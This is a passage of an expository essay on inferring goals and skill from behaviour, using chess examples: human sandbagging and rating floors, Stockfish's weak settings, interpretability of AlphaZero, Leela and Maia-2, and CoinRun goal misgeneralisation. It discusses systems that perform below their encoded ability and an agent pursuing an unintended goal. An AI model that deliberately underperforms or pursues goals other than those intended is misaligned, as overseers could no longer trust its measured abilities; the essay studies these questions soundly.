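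People also draw conclusions from how someone's behaviour changes when they are being watched. *Action understanding with presentational goals*, by Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, describes an experiment in which 100 people read picture stories about characters called Red, Green and Purple. In one story, Red and Green both prefer apples, and Red chooses first from an apple and an orange. Red takes the apple when Purple is away, but takes the orange and leaves the apple for Green when Purple is watching. The natural conclusion is that Red wants Purple to think that Red likes Green.

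Participants' answers about what Red wanted Purple to think correlated at 0.96 with the predictions of a model based on the same kind of backward reasoning. The model was much worse at predicting how much participants thought Red cared about Purple's opinion, with a correlation of 0.52. That correlation rose to 0.97 after the researchers made two changes, one of which was to have the model assume that people conclude Red cares if Red acted differently when watched. The researchers made these changes after seeing the results, so the improvement is weaker evidence than the 0.96 correlation, but it does suggest that people partly rely on this shortcut.

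### Losing on purpose in rated chess

A tournament organiser using the same shortcut would be suspicious of a player who wins her casual games and loses her rated ones. Many chess tournaments have separate sections, with cash prizes, for players below a certain rating. A strong player can lower her rating by deliberately losing unimportant games, then enter a section where she is much better than everyone else. Chess players call this *sandbagging*, and FIDE treats it as a form of cheating.

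A chess organiser could check whether a player does badly in unimportant games but excellently when there is a large prize. He could also look for games in which a player makes strong moves for two hours and then gives away a rook. But honest players also concentrate harder for money, and anyone can give away a rook by accident. A clever player who is losing on purpose will do it slowly, with small mistakes that look like poor form.

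Even very good evidence would depend on assumptions about what players want. The organiser assumes that people want the prize. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations, in which a player wants the opposite of what she seems to want and consistently acts against that goal, would also fit her results in every one of these tests. He can reasonably ignore these explanations because of what he already knows about people, but the scoresheets don't rule them out.

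The United States Chess Federation therefore has a rule that doesn't require proof of intent. It gives each established player a *rating floor*, normally 200 points below her highest rating, rounded down to the nearest hundred. A player who once reached 1941 can't fall below 1700, so she can't enter a section for players under 1600 however many games she throws. The federation also sets floors for players who win large prizes in sections limited by rating.

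The rating floor makes deliberate losing less profitable, even if no one can detect it. It also applies to an honest 75-year-old whose play has declined and who keeps losing to lower-rated players.

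## Game-playing systems trained to win

Anyone who wants an easier game can set Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to play badly. Its public source code shows exactly how the weaker setting chooses worse moves, whereas a tournament organiser can only guess how a human player loses on purpose.

### One engine at two strengths

Stockfish has separate code for the final goal, evaluation and search. The goal is represented by scores for finished games. A player with no legal move gets the lowest possible score if her king is in check and a draw if it isn't, and a quick mate scores higher than a slow one. If the game isn't over, a neural network estimates how good the position is. According to Stockfish's FAQ, an advantage of one pawn now means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The code also contains the rules, so Stockfish doesn't have Shallow Green's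 trouble with castling or en passant.

The search works much as Shannon proposed. It looks one half-move ahead (a move by one side), then two, then three, for as long as time allows. To find a mate in five, it must look nine half-moves ahead. Like the model of four-in-a-row players, it saves time by pruning moves that look bad. In deep searches, version 15.1 considers an average of about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 legal moves at each step, so it sometimes misses a short mate that a simpler program would find.

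The weaker settings run from 0 to 19 and cover ratings from about 1320 to 3190, according to a comment in Stockfish's code. At setting 5, the program chooses its move after looking six half-moves ahead. It takes at least four candidate moves, if the position has that many, adjusts their scores by a partly random amount, and picks the move with the highest total. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) records a fix to this code and notes that the code runs only when the user has limited the program's strength. If time remains, Stockfish keeps searching deeper, but it still plays the move it picked earlier.

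The program uses the same scores for mate and the same evaluation network at a rating of 1320 as at 3190. The two settings differ in how much the program searches before choosing a move, and in the noise added at the end. Even at the weak setting, the program searches for the best move, and another piece of code then interferes with the result. No part of the search looks for losing moves, so the weak setting is unlike the father who loses to his daughter. Playing like a 1320 is the user's goal rather than the program's.

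Even with access to the source code, an observer has to be careful when interpreting labels. Stockfish computes a number called "optimism" from its recent scores for a move, but the name isn't evidence that the program has a hopeful attitude. It also adds a tiny random amount to the score for a draw. This helps the search deal with repeated positions and doesn't mean that the program's preference about draws keeps changing.

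### How AlphaZero improves

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without a human-written formula for evaluating positions. Its neural network has two outputs. The *policy* output gives each legal move a probability, and the *value* output predicts the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains how Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, uses these outputs. A tree search spends most of its time on moves that the policy output favours or that lead to positions with good predicted results. The program then plays the move that the search visited most.

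The search also produces training data. Suppose it visits the moves in a position 800 times, with 600 visits to a knight move, 150 to a pawn move and 50 to a rook move. Training then pushes the policy output towards 75, 19 and 6 per cent for those moves. It also pushes the value output towards the actual result of the game. The next search starts from better suggestions and predictions, so it produces better training data.

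A late version of AlphaZero beats an early one because its network has learned more, so it evaluates positions better and directs the same amount of search to more promising moves. This improvement doesn't require a change to the definition of a win or the search procedure.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined this learning with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. They probed every layer of the network at many points in training. The probes could reliably reconstruct many human chess concepts, though usually not completely, and the concepts developed very consistently. McGrath and colleagues also tracked how the weight of each concept in the network's predictions, similar to a weight in Shannon's formula, changed during training.

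A probe can find information that a network never uses. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) therefore combined probes with tests of play to study an AlphaZero program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The program began to do better on the tests of play about halfway through training. One of the concepts was the bridge, a pair of stones that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them. The network's information about bridges became usable about 60 per cent of the way through training.

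The complete program passed the tests earlier in training than the policy output did alone, as one would expect if the search has to find something before the network can learn it. Beginners similarly move from search to stored knowledge when they calculate the same mate many times and eventually recognise it at sight.

At the end of training, the Hex program still failed 25 per cent of the tests designed to tempt it into playing a move that couldn't affect the game. Such a move doesn't hurt its chances in a game it has already won, so these failures don't necessarily show a gap in its understanding.

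AlphaZero's strength at chess may not be due to knowledge alone. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, found features in its games that are absent from human games, and turned some of its concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. They list motivation and objectives among the differences between AlphaZero and human players, since AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions accurately. A grandmaster, by contrast, may prefer a slightly worse move because it is harder for a tired opponent to answer.

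### Playing without the search

Leela can also play without its tree search, by choosing the move its policy output gives the highest probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network alone reached a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess, where new players start at 1500. Sandmann and colleagues measured ratings between 2099 and 2306 for the same network, depending on how much time the players had. They made it choose its first five moves partly at random, which may explain some of the gap.

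The network has therefore kept much of its skill, but not all of it. It solved 88.6 per cent of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also collected puzzles in which the network alone chose the wrong move, and applied the kind of search used in training to them. In 99.4 per cent of these puzzles, the search visited the right move more often than any other move.

A large network might have learned to look ahead internally, so removing the separate search code does not necessarily leave only evaluation and pattern recognition. It would in Stockfish, where all the search is in that code.

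Jenner and colleagues looked for this in Leela's network, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate block of internal activity for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have only one winning move. They removed the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500.

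In one position, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 before choosing the knight move.

To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the right move changed. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity on one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered position. If the probability of the original right move dropped, the replaced activity must have held information the network needed.

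In the eleventh layer, replacing the activity on the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example) had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most important of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, had a much smaller average effect, enough to cut 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

Two further experiments suggest how the information travels. One of the network's attention heads, which are components that pass information between squares, often passes it from the square of the later move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent in the probability the network gives the correct move. They also trained a probe to predict the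 square of the later move, and it was right 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe can't have been solving the puzzles itself.

These results apply to the selected puzzles, not to chess in general. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent before selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also studied only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

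Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network looks ahead. In positions with two about equally good moves, disturbing the network's activity on a square from later in the line following one move often made the network more likely to choose the other. Cruz also traced look-ahead as far as the seventh half-move, where the signal was weak, but couldn't say whether the network is planning or recognising elaborate patterns.

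### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Sandmann and colleagues asked how well Leela would play if its last few layers contributed nothing. They sent each layer's activity more or less directly to the policy output and had the resulting players compete in a tournament.

| Layers used | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

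The early layers play like chess students. In one puzzle, they favour greedy captures, somewhat later layers favour checks, and only the complete network chooses the winning knight sacrifice. All these layers belong to one network that learned from the same games, though an observer who saw their moves separately might well decide that the weaker ones had different goals.

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer favours the right move but the complete network doesn't. About 87 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in most of them the network chooses a quiet move instead.

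The look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues still operates in these puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the complete network gave the right move a probability of 5.8 per cent. That probability fell to 1.0 per cent when the researchers cut the connection from the later move's square to the first move's square. The network's value output was also higher for the position after the right move in 97 per cent of the puzzles. So the network looks ahead and evaluates the outcome correctly, but still picks a different move.

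Sandmann and colleagues attribute the network's puzzle failures to a learned preference for safety. Its later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to those threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They haven't worked out exactly how the network implements the preference, and they tested the adjustment on only one network.

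The training objective doesn't explain these errors. On average, the search used in training would have put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. Safe moves are usually good, and the network seems to have learned a preference for them that it also applies in positions where they aren't. The last layer, where most of the error arises, also adds about 600 points to the network's rating. A chess player who castles out of habit after the queens have been traded makes a similar mistake.

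### Plans in a warehouse

Sokoban makes it easier to see what a plan inside a network might look like. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of internal planning in agents that learned Sokoban from rewards, without being given a planning program or a model of the game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in one such network. Some of the network's internal activity forms maps of future pushes. For instance, strong activity at a square in one map means that a box there will be pushed to the right.

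The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and obstacles suppress them. The connections that extend a path encode how each action changes a position, so they contain part of a world model. A programmer would probably have written the world model and the search separately, but in this network the same connections contribute to both. Even with complete access to a player's internals, researchers may therefore not find five separate parts to compare one by one.

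### The runner and the coin

All these systems get better at the task their designers intended, but in the video game CoinRun, an agent can become very good at a different one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right.

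In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent stays competent in the new levels but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end.

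An agent that runs to the right will still bump into many of the coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about preventing this failure, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come entirely from the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

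During training, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on every level, so the rewards could not favour one goal over the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that even modest variation in the coin's position is enough to fix this. When the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

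Someone who thinks that skill is a matter of world models can instead say that the original agent wants the reward but has a false belief about where it comes from. Reaching the far wall has always led to the reward, so the agent expects it to do so again. On this reading, the agent resembles Clara, who took the black queen by mistake.

Clara would want her move back once someone pointed out the pawn on a2, and a person who had made the CoinRun agent's mistake would turn back if she heard that only the coin counts. But nobody can tell the agent this, because it only receives pictures of the level and returns actions. The obvious way to correct it is to retrain it with rewards for collecting coins that aren't at the end of the level. On either reading, we would expect it to start going for the coin, and the training does the same thing to the network whether we describe the result as a new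 goal or a corrected belief.

For this agent, then, the two readings seem to describe the same fact. They would describe different facts in an agent that had one component for predicting rewards and another for planning how to obtain them. If a researcher could correct only the predictions, and the agent then went to the coin without further training, it would make sense to say that it had been misinformed. Without such a division, "it wants to reach the end" is the shorter description, and it predicts the agent's behaviour better than "it wants the coin" does.

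Even the shorter description may go beyond the evidence, because in these levels running to the right amounts to reaching the end. A level that ended on the left would help distinguish the two.

Whichever description is best, the agent's low score comes from where it heads, not from clumsiness. Another agent that avoids obstacles equally well, but learned from levels where the coins' positions varied, collects more coins. Chess players who both want to win rarely differ in what they are aiming for.

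### Where the goal is

Stockfish's goal is written in code that it runs during every game. If a programmer reversed its scores for checkmate and its evaluations of positions, the program would search just as well for a way to lose.

AlphaZero's goal is harder to locate. Its value output only predicts results, and a player who wanted to lose could use the same predictions to choose the moves with the worst expected results. The preference for good results comes from the search, which a programmer could change to prefer bad ones. The policy output would then hinder the search, because it was trained on searches for winning moves and would still favor them.

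When Leela's network plays alone, it has no search to select moves that lead to good results. It represents the later moves of a winning line, but studies of its look-ahead haven't found a separate part that represents winning as the purpose of those moves. The value output predicts who will win, but it can't be what directs the network's choice, because in nearly all the puzzles with a discarded solution, the network plays a move that this output rates as worse.

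The Sokoban network builds paths backwards from the marked squares, so these squares play much the same role in its plans as a goal does in a person's. The CoinRun experiments provide no comparable evidence from inside the agent. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin only during training, and the trained agent, which no longer receives that reward, runs past the coin.

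## Chess networks that imitate players of different strength

An early version of AlphaZero and a late one have different weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it is hard to tell which of their many differences makes the late one stronger. Networks trained to imitate human players allow a cleaner comparison. A researcher can enter a position and a rating of 1100 for the player to move, see the network pick a blunder, then change the rating to 1900 and see it pick the best move. The position and the weights are the same both times, and the network does no tree search. It can evidently find the best move, so the question is why it doesn't play that move at 1100.

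These networks learn to predict the move that a person actually played, good or bad. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced a family called Maia. The Maia networks are based on AlphaZero's design but choose moves without a tree search, because searching made their predictions of human moves worse. Each network learned from players of one strength, so comparing two of them still meant comparing different sets of weights.

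### A network that guesses how strong the players are

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on the written moves of 16 million Lichess games. The models learned only to predict the next character of a game record, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against Stockfish's weakest level, rated about 1300. In a sample of 100 games, none matched a training game by the tenth turn, so the model can't have been repeating memorised games.

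Karvonen used probes to find out what the larger model represents. One set identified what stood on each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 74.7 per cent on an untrained network with random weights, but guessing "empty" for every square would be right at least half the time. Another probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050, with 90.5 per cent accuracy on the trained model and 69.3 per cent on the untrained one. The model was never given any ratings. It seems to have learned to estimate strength because strong and weak players continue a game differently.

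To check that the model uses its internal representation of the board, Karvonen edited that representation. He found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the activity that represented that piece on that square, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. He then measured what percentage of the model's next moves would be legal if the piece really were gone. Without the edit, only 40.5 per cent were legal, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92 per cent were. In one example, the edit also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

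He edited the model's estimate of the players' strength in a similar way. He averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to skill, and adding it should make the model continue the game as if the players were stronger. The table gives the model's score against Stockfish's weakest level, counting a draw as half a win.

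| Model and starting position | No change (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drop after subtracting skill is weak evidence by itself, because almost any interference with a network can make it play worse, though Karvonen did check that the model still made legal moves more than 98 per cent of the time. Improvements are harder to produce by accident. The largest came in games that began with 20 random moves, where the 16-layer model's score rose by a factor of 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that such a game looks like one between very bad players, so the model predicts more bad moves. The probe for strength supports this explanation, since it classified 99.4 per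 cent of 4,000 such games as low skill. The model seems to have been playing well below its ability in these games because it estimated the players' skill as low.

### One network with eleven settings

Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) takes as inputs the current position and the ratings of both players, sorted into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It was trained on 169 million Lichess games, and on a standard test it correctly predicts about 53 per cent of the moves people played. No model could get close to 100 per cent, because the same person may choose different moves in the same position.

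The network first turns the board into a set of features, without using the players' ratings. Two blocks then combine these features, and the ratings affect how much attention each feature gets. A final layer converts the result into a score for each move. This layer is the same for every rating and doesn't receive the ratings as input.

Tang and colleagues give the example of a puzzle with a mate in one. As the rating Maia-2 imitates rises from 1100 to 1900, the probability it gives to the mating move rises steadily from 0.22 to 0.45, and the mate becomes its first choice at 1500. In about 22 per cent of positions in their sample, the network picks a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it.

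### Does the network encode less at low ratings?

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used these positions to compare two explanations of Maia-2's weaker play. At low ratings, the network may encode less knowledge of the position, or it may encode the same knowledge but use it differently. They kept only the 1,147,280 positions where Maia-2's move at the lowest rating is a blunder, meaning it cuts the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move.

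They then wrote exact definitions of 172 chess concepts that a computer can check from the board alone:

- 128 concern threats, such as whether the opponent attacks the player's piece on e4 more times than she defends it.
- 4 concern the safety of kings and queens.
- 17 are tactical patterns, namely forks (one piece attacking two others) and pins.
- 23 concern the structure of the position, such as open files and possible captures on certain squares.

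These concepts are relevant to the blunders. In 93.6 per cent of the positions, the move the network picks at low ratings fails to deal with at least one concept that the move it picks at high ratings deals with.

Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each rating, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the 11 ratings for a typical concept. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest, so the network also encodes the concepts in much the same form at every rating.

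Part of this stability comes from the network's design. The first stage can't depend on the ratings, and the later blocks add to its features instead of replacing them, so the network should still represent most facts about the board at any rating.

Other kinds of knowledge do vary with rating. Tang and colleagues had earlier trained probes to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position from Maia-2's activity. After the point where the ratings enter the network, these probes did worse at low ratings than at high ones, while probes for simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the queen, did about as well at all ratings. At 1100, the network still represents which pieces are under attack, but its last stages represent who is winning less accurately. Neither explanation accounts for all of this. The probes also predicted the evaluation better before the ratings entered than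 afterwards, so some of the knowledge that seems to be missing at low ratings is present earlier in the network.

### Recovering the better move

The network may still not use the information that probes can read from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in pictures. Probes could read the count from parts of the last layer, but replacing the activity there didn't change the networks' answers.

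Jiao and colleagues therefore tried to make the network choose the better moves at its low settings. They retrained only the output layer to choose the best move, separately for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. They also tried amplifying the internal features most closely associated with a concept, leaving the output layer unchanged. To find these features, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the chess network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

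A made-up example shows how both methods could work. Suppose a player's knight is under attack, and she can either save it or capture a pawn. The output layer scores saving the knight by the strength of a "threat" signal and capturing the pawn by the strength of a "capture" signal.

| | Threat signal | Capture signal | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 3 | 2 | Save the knight |
| Low rating | 3 | 4 | Capture the pawn |
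| Low rating, output layer counts the threat double | 3 (counts as 6) | 4 | Save the knight |
| Low rating, threat signal amplified | 6 | 4 | Save the knight |

A probe would detect the threat equally well in the first two rows, even though the moves differ. The output layer is also the same in both, so the difference in moves must arise earlier in the network, where the rating changed the other signal.

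Both methods partly worked on the real network. The next table shows how often the network chose the best move in positions that the researchers hadn't used for training. As a control, they also amplified features picked at random.

| Rating entered | Original network (%) | Random features amplified (%) | Relevant features amplified (%) | Output layer retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
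| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The starting point is low because the positions were selected as ones where the network blunders at its lowest setting. The first row isn't zero because it also includes the setting for players rated 1100 to 1199. The improvement is still large. The output layer can only reweight what it receives from the rest of the network, so at low ratings the network must already have contained most of what it needed to find the best move.

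### How much the retraining proves

Some of the recovered chess knowledge may also have come from the retraining itself, because the researchers showed the new output layers the right answers. A layer might have learned from those answers that a player should usually move a knight that is under attack.

To limit this problem, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of output layers only on the network's activity at its highest rating setting. These layers still raised accuracy in the lowest band to 80.0 per cent, nearly as much as the first set had. This rules out the possibility that the first set had merely learned to correct the peculiarities of low ratings.

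This result doesn't rule out that a layer simply responds to the threat in question every time, without being able to judge when a threat is worth ignoring. That strategy could do fairly well because every position used to train and test a layer was one where the best move deals with that layer's concept. On positions involving other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original network in all but the lowest band. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer recovers specific knowledge instead of improving play in general. These results also mean that the method has not turned Maia-2's lowest setting into a good all-round player.

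Amplifying features better tests whether the network itself uses the knowledge, because the original output layer still chooses the move. The relevant features had a much larger effect than random ones, and probe accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so these features influence the choice. But the researchers tuned the amplification strength to produce as many best moves as possible, and in the lowest band the network still missed the best move more than half the time.

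The conclusion is also limited because the study uses only positions that Maia-2 solves at its highest setting. This excludes every position where the network fails at all ratings, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge. The study can therefore explain why the network plays bad moves in positions it can solve, but not how much of its weak play comes from ignorance.

The concepts also describe only the current board. Clara, who took the black queen and let a pawn become a new queen, would have passed a test on all 172 concepts. She needed to know what would happen after Black recaptured. Jiao and colleagues leave this kind of knowledge, about how play continues, to future work.

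Even with these limits, the study gives a clear example of how a weak score can understate a system's ability. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models asked to act like beginners work the same way, or that a weak answer is a sign of deliberate concealment.

### Using later layers more

A study of Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2, suggests that one form of "using knowledge differently" is relying more on later stages of the network. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer* and report that it predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves on a test where Maia-2 predicts 52.0 per cent. Maia-3 represents any rating as a mixture of two learned sets of numbers, one for very weak play and one for very strong play, so a researcher can raise the rating smoothly.

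Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied the player rating given to the network and switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn. He measured how much each head mattered to forks that attack the king and queen together. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average position of the heads that mattered moved deeper into the eight-layer network, by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks and just over half a layer for forks by other pieces. One early head contributed about the same amount throughout, while the contribution of two later heads to knight forks grew four to eight times.

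The network runs all eight layers at every rating, so it does no more computing for a strong player than for a weak one. At higher ratings, though, more of the later layers' computing affects the move. If the later heads compute things that the early ones don't, part of the difference between ratings would resemble deeper search more than better use of stored facts. Litman compares this to human players, who plan further ahead as they improve. But the shift toward later layers was about the same size for mates in one, two and three moves, so it doesn't seem to depend on how far ahead a player has to look. It also occurred for quiet moves and even for blunders, which makes it hard to say what the later layers contribute.

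### The predictor and the player it imitates

When Maia-2 picks a blunder at a rating of 1100, it may be imitating players correctly. It was trained to match the moves of people with that rating, so if most of them would blunder in that position, the blunder is the correct prediction. By this measure, the retrained output layers made the network worse at imitation, because they gave moves that players rated 1100 would probably have missed.

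In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) draw a similar distinction between a *simulator*, such as a language model, and the characters it produces, which they call *simulacra*. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals if the simulator plays the part convincingly, but in their view the simulator has none of its own. The distinction matters for Maia-2 even if that last claim is wrong. Maia-2's training objective was the same at every rating, but the player it imitates changes with the rating, as does what that player notices and perhaps what she is aiming for. So "it doesn't know the knight is attacked" may be true of the imitated player and false of the network.

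A predictor can be stronger than everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks like Karvonen's on games by players rated no higher than 1000. When the network almost always played the move to which it gave the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1500. If each player finds the good move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes, the good move is the most likely one, so a network that always picks it plays better than any of the players. This advantage depends on players making different mistakes, and a network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Maia-2's low settings show the opposite effect in Jiao and colleagues' positions, where a blunder is the network's first choice only if it predicts that many weak players will make the same one.

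### Why a different use is not yet a different goal

The experiments don't show that Maia-2 has the goal of winning at 1900 and a different goal at 1100. In the made-up example, the low rating raised the capture signal from 2 to 4. That signal could represent a preference for captures, an overoptimistic belief about what captures lead to, or a failure to consider the reply. In each case the threat would remain encoded and retraining would recover the better move, so evidence of unused knowledge can't distinguish between these explanations.

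Maia-2's moves are evidence against the more extreme differences in goals, such as weak players trying to lose. Tang and colleagues found that changing the player's own rating changed the network's move in at most about 22 per cent of positions. A player who was trying to lose would presumably disagree with a strong player much more often. At low ratings, the network also chooses the moves that weak human players tend to choose, and nearly all of those players were trying to win.

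If the network itself has a goal, the simplest description of that goal is to predict the move of a player with the given rating. This stays the same at every setting, and only the rating changes. Showing that the goal changes would require further evidence, for example that at a rating of 1100 the network pursues a particular result across many positions and finds new ways to reach it when the usual one is blocked.

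### Simulated beginners and real ones

The Maia-2 study also gives no reason to think that human beginners know what masters know but don't use it. Maia-2 uses the same weights to predict players at all 11 skill levels, including experts who respond to threats that beginners overlook, so it has to encode those threats. It learned to do this partly from strong players' games. A beginner has never had to predict an expert's moves and may never have learned to notice the threats.

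Researchers who build simulated students to test teaching methods face the same difference. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) reports that when a language model plays a student, its own competence fills in whatever the role leaves open, and it seldom makes the errors that real learners make. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) removes knowledge from the model instead of asking it to pretend. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that designers state what their simulated learner knows and how its errors arise. However well Maia-2 predicted a beginner's moves, it would fail as a model of her knowledge if we assumed she knew everything that probes can read from it.

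Some human blunders may still resemble the network's. A girl who leaves her knight where a pawn can take it might answer correctly if someone pointed to the knight and asked whether it was under attack. A coach could test this by asking her the same question about several positions, including some where nothing is attacked, and comparing her answers with her moves in those positions.

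## When a weak player can be said to have goals and intentions

A girl who leaves her knight where a pawn can take it presumably still wants to win. Shallow Green might make the same mistake, but people disagree about whether it wants anything. Some would deny that any chess program does. Others would say that Deep Blue wanted to beat Kasparov, but would hesitate to say that a program that plays as badly as Shallow Green wants to win.

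### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer starts with the state of its circuits and applies the laws of nature. This is too laborious for a whole game, but it is the right way to predict what happens when the machine isn't plugged in. From the *design stance*, the observer follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine carries them out properly. From the *intentional stance*, the observer expects the machine to play the most rational move, given its goals and information.

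Dennett thought the best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent did best to treat them like intelligent people. The intentional stance often can't predict the exact move, but Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that it can still rule out most legal moves. In a typical position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit.

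A computer doesn't have to be conscious for us to attribute goals and intentions to it. According to Dennett, an observer will make the same predictions whether he attributes beliefs or only "belief-analogues" to the machine. A player can therefore say that Stockfish is trying to checkmate her without taking a view on whether it feels anything.

### Predicting someone who plays badly

The intentional stance assumes rationality, so it fits weak players badly. Maia-2, a network that imitates players of a chosen rating, gives players rated 1100 a 22 per cent chance of finding one particular mate in one. If that is right, an observer who expects them to play the rational move there will be wrong almost four times in five. He will still do much better than by guessing a legal move at random, so the stance hasn't failed completely.

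Dennett says we begin by assuming that a chess computer is highly rational, and lower that estimate when its play reveals flaws. When a prediction fails, we first change what we think the player knows or wants, for instance by deciding that she didn't see the pawn, and we doubt her rationality only later. As the flaws accumulate, predictions become harder to make. On his account, if a player is bad enough, we eventually stop assuming rationality and return to the design stance, treating the player as a mechanism with known faults instead of reasoning about beliefs and goals.

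Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that people attribute mistakes in reasoning to each other all the time. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An astronaut who sends his craft into a spin may have made an error in his calculations, or forgotten about an asteroid he can see through the window. These are ordinary explanations in terms of beliefs, but they make no sense if a believer must believe everything that follows from what he already believes.

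Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. One, the "hard line," is that the beliefs of someone who is not perfectly rational cannot be coherently described. Stich answers that we can coherently describe a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. The hard line would also imply that psychologists' experiments on errors in reasoning make no sense.

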